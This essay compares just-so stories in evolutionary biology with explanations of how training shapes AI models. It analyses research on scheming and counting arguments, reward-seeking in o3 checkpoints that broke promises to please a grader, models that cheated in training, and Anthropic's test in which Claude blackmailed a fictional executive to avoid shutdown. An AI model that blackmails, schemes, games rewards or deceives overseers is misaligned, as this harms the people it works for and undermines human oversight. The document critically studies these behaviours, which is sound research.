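Experiments like the one on deer mice are impossible in humans, so disputes about human traits depend on less direct evidence. For the female orgasm, the main alternative to adaptation was Symons's proposal that it is a byproduct of selection on men. Lloyd defended this proposal in her 2005 book *The Case of the Female Orgasm*, which examined about twenty evolutionary explanations, nearly all of them adaptive.

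Several of these explanations held that orgasm rewards women for having intercourse or strengthens their bond with a partner. That would make most sense if intercourse reliably led to orgasm. But Lloyd reviewed 32 surveys and found that only about a quarter of women always have an orgasm during intercourse, while about a third rarely or never do. Another was that orgasm helps draw sperm into the uterus. Lloyd found that nearly three-quarters of the samples in an important part of the evidence for this came from a single couple.

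The survey figures are weaker evidence against explanations that predict variation in orgasm, such as the idea that it helps women favor certain partners. In 2013 Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila tested a more general implication of adaptive accounts in a large sample of Finnish women. They found no direct relationship between how often women had orgasms and how many children they had. Contraception may have hidden a relationship that existed in the past.

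Zietsch and Santtila had also tested the byproduct hypothesis in 2011. They reasoned that if women's orgasms depend on genes that selection favored in men, brothers and sisters should resemble each other in how easily they reach orgasm. They found no such resemblance in opposite-sex pairs of twins or siblings. Lloyd and two colleagues replied that the byproduct hypothesis does not predict such a resemblance, because selection has acted on orgasm in men but not in women. They may be right, but then supporters of the hypothesis need to name some other result that would count against it.

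In 2016 Mihaela Pavlicev and Günter Wagner proposed a third explanation. Women ovulate on a regular cycle whether or not they have sex, but in rabbits and cats, mating causes the brain to release hormones that trigger ovulation. Pavlicev and Wagner argued that early mammals had this reflex too and that the female orgasm evolved from it. On this view, the reflex lost its original function when our ancestors began to ovulate without mating, and the orgasm began as part of an adaptation in females, whether or not it has a function now.

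The hypothesis implies that drugs that interfere with orgasm in people should also interfere with ovulation in rabbits. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, often makes orgasm more difficult. In 2019 Pavlicev, Wagner and their colleagues gave female rabbits fluoxetine every day for two weeks and then let them mate. The treated rabbits had 30 percent fewer ovulations than untreated ones.

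To test whether fluoxetine had simply affected the ovaries, the researchers gave other rabbits a hormone injection that causes ovulation without mating. Fluoxetine reduced ovulations in these rabbits by only 8 percent, which was not statistically significant. The drug's main effect therefore seems to be on the brain's response to mating.

If fluoxetine had made no difference to ovulation, that would have cast serious doubt on Pavlicev and Wagner's hypothesis. But the drug affects serotonin, which has many functions in the brain, so it could have disrupted ovulation even if the rabbits' reflex is unrelated to human orgasm. The result therefore supports the hypothesis only moderately. Testing several drugs, including some that make orgasm easier, would provide stronger evidence.

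The experiment also does not show why women still have orgasms. Symons's explanation may account for that, or the orgasm may have acquired a new function. It helped to ask where the trait came from as well as what it is for, as Lloyd's criticism of the usual research question would suggest.

### Which traits this evidence can reach

Deer mice were an unusually favorable case because a single gene has a large effect on their color, pale and dark mice both still exist, and the selection was recent. Most disputed human traits have none of these advantages.

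Many traits depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect. Selection can change such a trait by making many variants slightly more or less common, without any one of them sweeping through the population. Researchers have looked for this by adding up the small differences, and several studies concluded that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and most of the evidence disappeared. The earlier data had apparently confused genetic effects on height with differences in ancestry. Selection on psychological traits will be harder to detect, because they are harder to measure than height.

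Human population history adds to the difficulty. Kreitman warned that our species has expanded, migrated and mixed so much that an unusual pattern in a single gene will always have a plausible explanation other than selection. The gene FOXP2 is an example. People with a damaged copy have serious difficulty with speech, and in 2002 Wolfgang Enard and his colleagues reported signs of a recent sweep there in DNA from 20 people. The finding became famous as evidence that selection had favored language. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and her colleagues found no evidence of a recent sweep in a much larger and more varied sample. The original signal seems to have come from the mix of people in the small sample. Selection may still have acted on the gene earlier, since the traces of a sweep fade with time.

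Comparisons between species, like McDonald and Kreitman's, can detect older selection on proteins, but they do not identify the function it favored. For a trait that all living humans have, such as the chin, biologists cannot compare the survival of people with and without it. They have to rely on measurements of skulls and jaws from related species, as von Cramon-Taubadel and her colleagues did. Biologists studying the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* have only the bones to examine.

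## Whether the charge applies to stories about how AI models were trained

An explanation of how training shaped a model should be much easier to test than an explanation of *Tyrannosaurus*'s front legs, because developers can retrain a model with one thing changed and save checkpoints along the way, while nobody can rerun evolution. But people who explain models do not always run these tests, and some researchers think many of their explanations are just-so stories.

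### Leftovers in finished networks

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra made this charge in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. Her subject was interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, the webs of simple connected units ("neurons") that make up a language model. Researchers usually examine a network after training. They might find a neuron that responds only to pictures of cats and conclude that the network relies on it to recognize cats. Saphra called this habit creationism because it ignores how the network developed.

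She argued that several different histories could have produced a finished network, as with a living animal, though she did not claim that training is biological evolution. A structure inside the network may once have had a use and lost it, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect of training that never did anything. Structures that have lost their use are especially likely in language models, because these models change so much during training. Early on, they behave like crude programs that guess each word from the few words before it, and they learn grammar later.

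Saphra discussed the selective neurons again in a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. When researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, the networks classified images better, so the obvious story about what the neurons were for was wrong, at least for those networks.

Saphra thinks that testing for such mistakes by switching off a neuron in the finished network can also mislead. If a model gets worse at French when a researcher disables one neuron, that neuron may handle French, or it may have strong connections to many other parts of the network. Disabling it also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to French.

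Her remedy was to repeat the analysis on several checkpoints. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. She and her colleagues had tested this idea by studying how a language model learns grammar. The repeated analysis takes little extra work when the checkpoints already exist, as they do for some research models, such as the Pythia family.

She had needed the remedy in her own research. Her co-authors had trained the same kind of text classifier many times from different random starting points, and the models fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The team suspected that each run had become stuck in its own region of the possible parameter settings. But one cluster might have contained only slower runs, which would have joined the better cluster with more training. Checkpoints showed that some runs could get stuck. Models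 near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some others crossed to the better one.

Saphra also said that checkpoints cannot establish cause, since two things may appear together because something else caused both. A causal claim still needs an experiment, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Some claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain word. Like Gould and Lewontin, she gave examples of the fault without counting how often researchers commit it.

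### What developers can record and repeat

The charge should be weaker for training explanations because developers have much of the history, while biologists have to guess what ancestral bluebirds faced. A developer chose the training text and the tasks, and can keep every answer the model gave and its reward. Suppose someone says that a model flatters users because the people scoring its answers liked flattery. Anyone with the records can check whether flattering answers scored higher than blunt ones. If they did not, the explanation is probably wrong. Biologists would need something like a count of every ancestor's offspring to do the same check.

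Developers can also change one feature of training and repeat it. A commenter on the 2024 post *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* described a video-game experiment by Lauro Langosco and his colleagues. They trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. When they placed the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away, which is good evidence that the coin's fixed position had caused it.

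Rerunning training can also test less obvious explanations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became malicious in other ways, and even expressed a desire for world domination. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, the model had inferred from the cheating that the character it was playing was bad. If so, training a model to cheat on request should not make it malicious, much as a child can play a bully in a school play without becoming one. When Anthropic repeated the training with explicit requests to cheat, the model no longer expressed a desire for world domination.

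This result counts against the idea that cheating always spreads into other bad behavior, but it does not establish that the model drew a conclusion about its character. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the same remedy as narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, which would also explain why it helped. They add that the remedy works only partially and can still have unwanted effects.

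Chance also complicates reruns. Small accidents early in training can make two otherwise identical runs diverge, much as genetic drift can separate two populations. If a developer changes the data, reruns training once and sees a difference, chance may be the cause. Several runs with each version of the data would show whether the difference is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Saphra has used that variation to check whether a structure and a behavior are associated.

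### Who has the records

Most people who want to explain a commercial model lack this evidence. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom let outsiders look inside their models, that those that do rarely share checkpoints, and that chances to compare several runs of a large model are rarer still. Cost limits the developers too, because repeating a full training run takes about as much computing as the original. Most experiments therefore have to use small models or only the last stages of training, and the results may not hold for the model people actually use.

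Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wants outsiders to examine training runs routinely. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests an easy way to start. A developer would find two checkpoints close together in training that behave very differently, and share only the data the model saw between them. This greatly narrows the search for what caused the change, though something earlier in training may have helped make it possible.

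Even a careful search would miss some causes. A single faulty data set that teaches a model to deceive is fairly easy to find and remove. If hundreds of tasks each slightly reward deception, the cause is much harder to find, and removing any one task would make little difference. Apollo Research worries that a developer's staff will be under pressure to conclude that a failure had a single, isolated cause, because that kind is easier to fix. The developer's explanation might be true, but outsiders would have to take it on trust. Apollo Research hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it also has an interest in the matter, but that doesn't weaken its point about incentives.

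The training data are also an incomplete history of a model because developers intervene during training. When they see the model behaving badly, they may return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the scoring, or add examples of better behavior and continue training. After many rounds of this, the model's good behavior partly reflects which problems its developers noticed. Apollo Research wants developers to record each intervention and what prompted it. Without that record, someone could have every training example and still misunderstand why the model behaves well.

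### What "selection pressure" explains

Records help only if an explanation is definite enough to check against them. Critics say that explanations of the form "training put selection pressure on the model to do X" are often too vague for this. The phrase came up in a 2024 argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to pursue its own goals later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had set out a "counting argument" for expecting scheming. It holds that a very wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. More possible models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

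Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn to add. In one experiment, a network was trained to add using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers below 10,000. Almost every function that adds those 992 pairs correctly gets most of the others wrong, yet networks trained this way do give correct answers for pairs they were not trained on. Networks are able to represent the bad functions. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything new, but ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. Belrose and Pope concluded that one cannot predict what training will produce by counting possibilities and treating them as equally likely.

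Defenders replied that one should count the network's parameter settings rather than functions. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. This answers the addition example, but it makes the argument for scheming depend on which goals are simple for a neural network, which neither side could calculate. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the problem to drawing a random line across a circle. The line's likely length is undefined until someone specifies how to draw it.

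In the same discussion, a commenter offered a simpler reason to take scheming seriously. Job applicants and politicians are under selection pressure, and they often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. Another commenter objected that a lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers, can also be under "selection pressure" to give the right outputs. Nobody would expect it to hide its motives. Applying the same phrase to elections and to gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, does not show that they work alike.

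The first commenter had claimed only that the comparison makes scheming worth considering, and it does. But the objection is right that the phrase leaves out a difference. Politicians can already plan and deceive before anyone votes for them, whereas the question at issue was whether training would produce those abilities and combine them in this way.

People who call training a kind of selection also disagree about what it selects. Unlike natural selection, gradient descent needs no population. It calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors, then adjusts all the parameters together to reduce those errors. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts this as selection acting on the parameters. It accepts that the changes are not random but argues that they still meet Lewontin's general conditions for selection. *On the Parallels Between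 Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) applies the idea to patterns that exist in the network by chance before training. Gradient descent strengthens some of these patterns and weakens others. On this account, training does not keep generating new variation as evolution does. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single training run to the development of one organism. On this view, selection takes place among whole models, which companies copy, modify or abandon.

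A fourth proposal, in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to breeding. The comparison reflects that developers choose what to reward, though like breeders they may get other traits along with the one they wanted.

"Selection favored flattery" could mean that flattering answers got higher rewards during one training run, or that the company discarded models that flattered less. Both may be reasonable uses of the word "selection," but the first claim is about the reward records and the second is about the company's decisions, and either could be true without the other. An explanation that specifies neither is hard to test.

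### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) defined selection more precisely in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum. In their model, training selects "cognitive patterns", which are any computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach for trash when it sees some. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the AI's actions considerably in many situations. Training selects a pattern when the pattern gains influence.

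Someone using the model first asks what a pattern would make the AI do during training, then how those actions affect the pattern's influence once people are using the AI. Suppose a company trains a coding AI whose reward is the number of automatic tests its code passes plus a quality score from a second AI. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations produced the high-scoring answers, so a pattern that leads to high-scoring code tends to grow stronger.

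The last step is to account for how likely each pattern was apart from its rewards, which Mallen and Shlegeris call its implicit prior. These priors come partly from pretraining, which inclines a model to behave like the people whose writing it learned from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out 20 times as likely to have the motive its developers intended as to care about reward for its own sake. If training then multiplies the odds of caring about reward by five, the intended motive is still four times as likely. So the model may not end up with the pattern that earns the most reward.

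A behavior that training would reward may also never occur. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, because the models never happened to try them. Natural selection among animals likewise can only favor traits that arise.

### Different motives behind the same behavior

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the coding model the highest possible reward. The model could want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It could be a schemer, which wants something only a deployed model could get, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to be deployed. Or it could have a patchwork of narrow habits, such as passing tests in one kind of task and pleasing the judging model in another, that together happen to produce the best score.

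A model with the motive its developers intended would usually score slightly worse in training than one motivated by reward. If some of the automatic tests contain mistakes, a model motivated only to write correct code will fail them, while a model motivated by reward will write whatever passes.

A follow-up post from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that all the best-scoring motives lead to the same behavior in training, including cheating wherever cheating is rewarded, so the reward records cannot distinguish between them. In the terms used for Barash's bluebirds, the likelihood ratio is 1, and any preference for one motive over another has to come from the priors.

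The *Cerion* snails of the Bahamas pose a similar problem. They can grow their shells in 12 ways, and the benefit of the shells does not explain which way a given population uses. The difference may never matter for snails, but it could matter a great deal for models after training, because a model with a patchwork of habits might behave much as before, while a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it.

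Belrose and Pope doubted that there is a hidden fact here to discover. They discussed the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, given that the dots in a pond usually are flies. They thought evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that the same holds for training. This is fair as long as those situations stay the same, but the program in the video game behaved well only until somebody moved the coin.

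Researchers can also test language models in situations where two possible goals would lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed would be rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its answers. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

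For a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and this dependence had grown during training.

In a set of 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also tried documents about disagreements that did not involve the grader. The effect of those documents changed little over the run, while the effect of beliefs about the grader rose on average, so the rise is unlikely to be simply a result of later checkpoints absorbing documents more readily. The checkpoints cannot show which rewards were responsible, since nobody repeated the o3 run with different ones. The team came closer to showing this with another model,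 gpt-oss-120b. A version that had received extra training in cheating for reward shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The test also doesn't distinguish between two of the motives. A schemer that satisfies the grader to survive training would react to the documents much as a model that wants reward for its own sake would. Mallen and Shlegeris mention another test, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for something harmful. A model that wants only reward should accept, while a schemer should refuse in order to hide its motives. A model with good motives should also refuse, so refusal doesn't distinguish it from a schemer.

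### Forecasts and later explanations

The behavioral selection model can support claims made before or after training. People who use it afterwards have a great deal of freedom, because they can find a prior to explain whatever an AI model turns out to be like. Mallen and Shlegeris list several priors that favor different outcomes. Simplicity may favor a single general motive, such as wanting reward. The number of possible long-term goals favors scheming, if one accepts that kind of counting. Speed may favor a patchwork of habits, because habits need less reasoning. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post that turns part of the behavioral selection model into mathematics, adds that some motives may win because they raise an AI model's reward sooner.

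The order of events during training gives anyone explaining an AI's motives further freedom. If an AI tries a trick early on and loses reward for it, it may never try again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model will not help much if such accidents largely determine an AI's motives. The follow-up post adds that AIs may also change their motives by reflecting on them or by influencing one another, and that this could matter more than training does.

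A forecaster cannot use this freedom in the same way, because the result is not yet known. But forecasters can protect a forecast from evidence in other ways. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of this. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares training with evolution. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people use contraception, so Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to expect that training will give an AI the goals its developers want. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answers that millions of people use AI models every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discount this evidence by treating a model's present behavior as a poor guide to its true motives.

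Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that their forecast concerns much more capable systems. If so, good behavior today is about as likely whether they are right or wrong, so it should neither lower nor raise anyone's confidence in the forecast. To make the forecast testable before those systems exist, they would have to say what developers should see first, and by when.

Explanations of a disposition that a model is already known to have are more vulnerable to Gould and Lewontin's charge than forecasts are, because the person explaining can choose among pretraining text, rewards, side effects and chance until something fits. A vague forecast has a different fault, which is that it's unclear what would count against it. A definite forecast that fails is wrong, but it isn't a just-so story.

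An explanation devised after training is also easier to turn into a testable prediction, provided that someone has the training records. A developer can write down how the model should differ without the supposed cause, then rerun part of the training with that cause removed. It may take only days to find out whether the prediction was right.

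## Three training explanations and the tests they were given

Researchers have tested explanations of why a structure forms inside a small language model, why ChatGPT often mentions goblins, and why Claude would blackmail a fictional executive. Some of these tests are much better than others. Each can be judged by which rival explanations the researchers considered, what each rival predicted, what the researchers changed in training, and what they assumed without testing.

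### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by predicting words that its trainers have hidden in a passage. Its attention heads determine how much the model draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. Some heads specialize in grammar, though nobody programs them to. If BERT has to predict the last word of "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may give the most weight to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

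In 2019 one team showed that some of BERT's attention heads make links between words that often match the diagrams linguists draw of sentences. Another team deleted these heads from a trained model and found that this did more harm than deleting others. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, thought neither finding was enough to show that BERT uses the heads to handle grammar. The heads might be a spandrel, or a leftover from early training that the model no longer relies on but cannot lose without damage.

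In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra, one of the co-authors, explained what better evidence would look like. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they help a female tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinias' nests. Ornithologists later found two kinds of evidence for his explanation, while the camouflage explanation had nothing comparable. The parasites' favorite hosts have more individual markings than other birds, and a host species that spreads to an island without parasites gradually loses its intricate markings.

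For BERT, the equivalent of comparing species is comparing models. Chen and her colleagues used 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained from different random starting points. They measured how closely each model's heads followed sentence structure. They also gave each model a grammar test of sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", in which the model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability. The models whose heads followed sentence structure more closely did no better on the grammar test or at predicting hidden words.

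This seems to count against the obvious explanation. Saphra replied that the 25 models may not have differed enough in their heads for any effect to show. That could easily be an excuse, but it can be tested by deliberately creating larger differences.

Chen and her colleagues first looked at the order of events in three new training runs. In each, the grammar heads appeared abruptly after about 20,000 training steps, and the model's grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. A cause has to come before its effect, so the opposite order would have counted against the explanation. But some other change in the network could have produced both, with the heads appearing sooner.

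The experiment changed what training rewarded. Ordinarily, training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model guesses hidden words badly. Chen and her colleagues added a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

Training with a positive λ penalizes heads for linking words that belong together grammatically, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. They trained three models under each condition and compared them after 100,000 steps.

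The ordinary models got 74 percent of the sentence pairs right, and the suppressed models got 67 percent. This drop is good evidence that the heads matter, because suppressing a mere side effect should have made no difference to grammar. But Chen and colleagues wrote that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the suppressed models kept 17 of the 24 points that ordinary models gain over guessing. The researchers acknowledge that these models eventually learn other ways to represent some of the grammar.

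Promoting the structure made both the heads and the grammatical ability appear earlier, but the final grammar score was still 74 percent. The promoted models were also much worse at guessing hidden words, with a loss of 2.39 compared with 1.77. The unchanged grammar score helps explain why the 25 finished models showed no correlation. Grammatical ability may depend on the heads reaching some threshold, as Chen and her colleagues suggest, and not improve beyond it. If all 25 models had passed that threshold, the remaining differences in their heads would not affect their grammar scores.

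One weakness is that the penalty may have changed more than the heads. It discouraged any head from linking related words strongly, so it may have deprived the model of information it needs for grammar and would normally get in several ways. Chen and her colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the heads, but point out that whenever they made the structure appear earlier or later, the jump in grammar still came after it. Penalizing links between unrelated words at similar distances would be a useful further control.

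Another part of their account is closer to a just-so story. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps produced models slightly better at guessing words than ordinary ones, with a loss of 1.75. Chen and her colleagues proposed that the grammar heads are a simple strategy that crowds out a better one, which uses more distant words. In support, they found that suppressed models learned to use long passages sooner. But they intervened only on the grammar heads, not on the supposed competitor, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

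### OpenAI's goblins

BERT is tiny by current standards, so a university team could train it many times. OpenAI had a much larger model to explain when ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward used in training.

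ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblins. That is about 78 times as many goblins per response as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/33.3 × 97.5/2.5).

OpenAI explicitly considered one rival explanation, which was that the model had picked up a general internet trend. It reasoned that such a trend should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This counts against a trend among writers in general, but a trend among nerdy writers might well show up mainly in responses that imitate them. People who choose a Nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

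The instructions could also explain the goblins, since a model told to be playful may mention them without ever having been rewarded for it. OpenAI agreed that the instructions explained part of the habit. But it also measured how often the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy instructions, and the mentions increased as training went on. The instructions alone cannot explain that increase, so something in training must have contributed.

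OpenAI checked the reward records, using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no preference would favor the creatures in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3 percent of the time, and with more datasets the same share would be even less likely to arise by chance. The preference was therefore probably real. Its size is unknown because OpenAI reported the share of datasets in which goblins scored higher, but not how much higher they scored.

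The Nerdy reward applied only to Nerdy training, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. It found that mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, and concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. Transfer would produce this pattern, but a cause that acted on all of the training at once would too, so the finding does little to show which one occurred.

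OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples in later fine-tuning. If rewarded answers mention goblins, the examples will too, and the next model will mention them more. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the data contained examples that could sustain such a loop, but not that the Nerdy reward had put them there.

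In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. This would have happened whether or not the reward had caused the habit, because two-thirds of the goblins came from Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause. The rise fits the feedback loop, but one might also expect a rise without the Nerdy personality if the main cause was something else.

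For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. In Codex, it also told GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures. These changes are sensible, but they are a poor test of whether the reward caused the behavior. If a later model stops talking about goblins, the filter might be responsible, and the reward might have mattered little. The account also includes no figures for a model trained after the changes.

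OpenAI reports no matched training run without the reward, which would have been the clearest test. It could have repeated the Nerdy training several times from an earlier checkpoint, using the original reward in some runs and, in the others, a version that neither favored nor penalized mentions of creatures. If OpenAI's explanation is right, mentions of goblins should increase only with the original reward, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. If they increased just as much with the modified reward, the explanation would be wrong.

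The explanation is still probably right. The reward records could have shown no preference for creatures, but they showed one in the part of training where the habit was concentrated. The habit was harmless, so OpenAI may reasonably have preferred to fix it and move on. The reward doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in the first place, because a reward can only reinforce words that the model already uses.

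### Blackmail in a fictional company

In a test Anthropic published in 2025, an AI model with access to a fictional company's email discovered that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Anthropic has said it has not seen Claude do this in real use.

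*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) considered three hypotheses to explain Claude's behavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. It might have been a side effect of training on other work, such as coding. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test let the model send emails on its own.

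They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The results from other companies' models fit this fairly well. Models from Google and OpenAI are unlikely to share a mistake in Anthropic's rewards, but they were trained on much of the same internet text. However, they were also tested in the same contrived scenario, which may have been enough by itself to produce the results.

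If safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, more of that training should make blackmail more common. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version of the report, describes a scaled-down run of the training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. This counts against the accidental-reward explanation and fits the explanation that the training was mostly irrelevant to the test.

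The same run does little to test whether training on coding and similar work caused the blackmail, because the run concentrated on safety data. Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small model and found that behavior kept improving, which they took as evidence against both hypotheses they rejected. But they used only tasks that teach harmlessness. To rule out coding as the cause, they would have needed to repeat the reinforcement learning on coding tasks and show that blackmail did not increase.

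Kutasov and his co-authors also changed the AI's name in a related test, where the AI has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. They inferred that safety training had attached good behavior to the character of Claude, and that the model behaved worse when it was playing someone else. If safety training had been teaching the misconduct, one would expect more of it under the name Claude. But the result doesn't show where the other characters' behavior came from, and it concerns sabotage rather than blackmail.

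To test whether Claude's expectations about AI affected its behavior, the team took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. They then gave it some ordinary chat training and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories reduced misbehavior significantly, even though they were not about blackmail. With a larger collection that combined positive stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have), the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent.

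### Why a cure does not establish a cause

The team concluded that safety training had not prepared Claude for situations like Kyle's, and that Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI from fiction. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

Stories about good AI might reduce blackmail even if stories about bad AI did not cause it. Two of the team's other remedies illustrate this. One trained Claude on conversations in which a person describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Misbehavior across three test scenarios fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent, although Claude never faced a dilemma of its own in the training conversations. The other added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises. The tools were useless for the task, but behavior in the blackmail test and similar ones improved faster. These results don't show that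 Claude blackmailed Kyle because its training had lacked advice-giving or tool descriptions. The success of all these remedies is consistent with a gap in safety training, but it doesn't show what led Claude to blackmail where that training was missing.

The critical post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (a hyperstition is a prediction that brings itself about) makes this objection. In the discussion below the post, its author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have drawn on stories about people blackmailing people and cast itself as the resentful employee. The scenario encourages this because it includes an affair that has no apparent purpose except as material for blackmail. Or reinforcement learning may have given Claude a weak drive for power, and blackmail looked like a way to keep some. In either case, training on many stories about admirable AIs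 could have outweighed the original cause.

A defender of Anthropic replied in the same discussion that the positive stories are still evidence, because they show that material of the kind used in pretraining can change a model's behavior, even after later training. Fiction could therefore plausibly have had this effect. This is true, but it shows only that the proposed cause is possible. The positive stories would have been about equally likely to work if Claude had learned blackmail from stories about people, so their success does not favor either explanation.

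Some further tests would need no retraining. If Claude was imitating desperate employees, it should write blackmail about as often when the character facing dismissal is human. If the plot was responsible, giving the AI a realistic third option should make blackmail much less frequent. Fortune (2025) noted that an early version of the scenario left the model only two real choices, blackmail or replacement.

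Anthropic also made the claim about fiction more strongly on X than in the technical report. In that report, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. The public version attributes the behavior to the pretrained model without mentioning fiction. On X, however, Anthropic wrote that it believed the blackmail originally came from online writing that shows AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). This wording omits "most likely" but still presents the claim as a belief.

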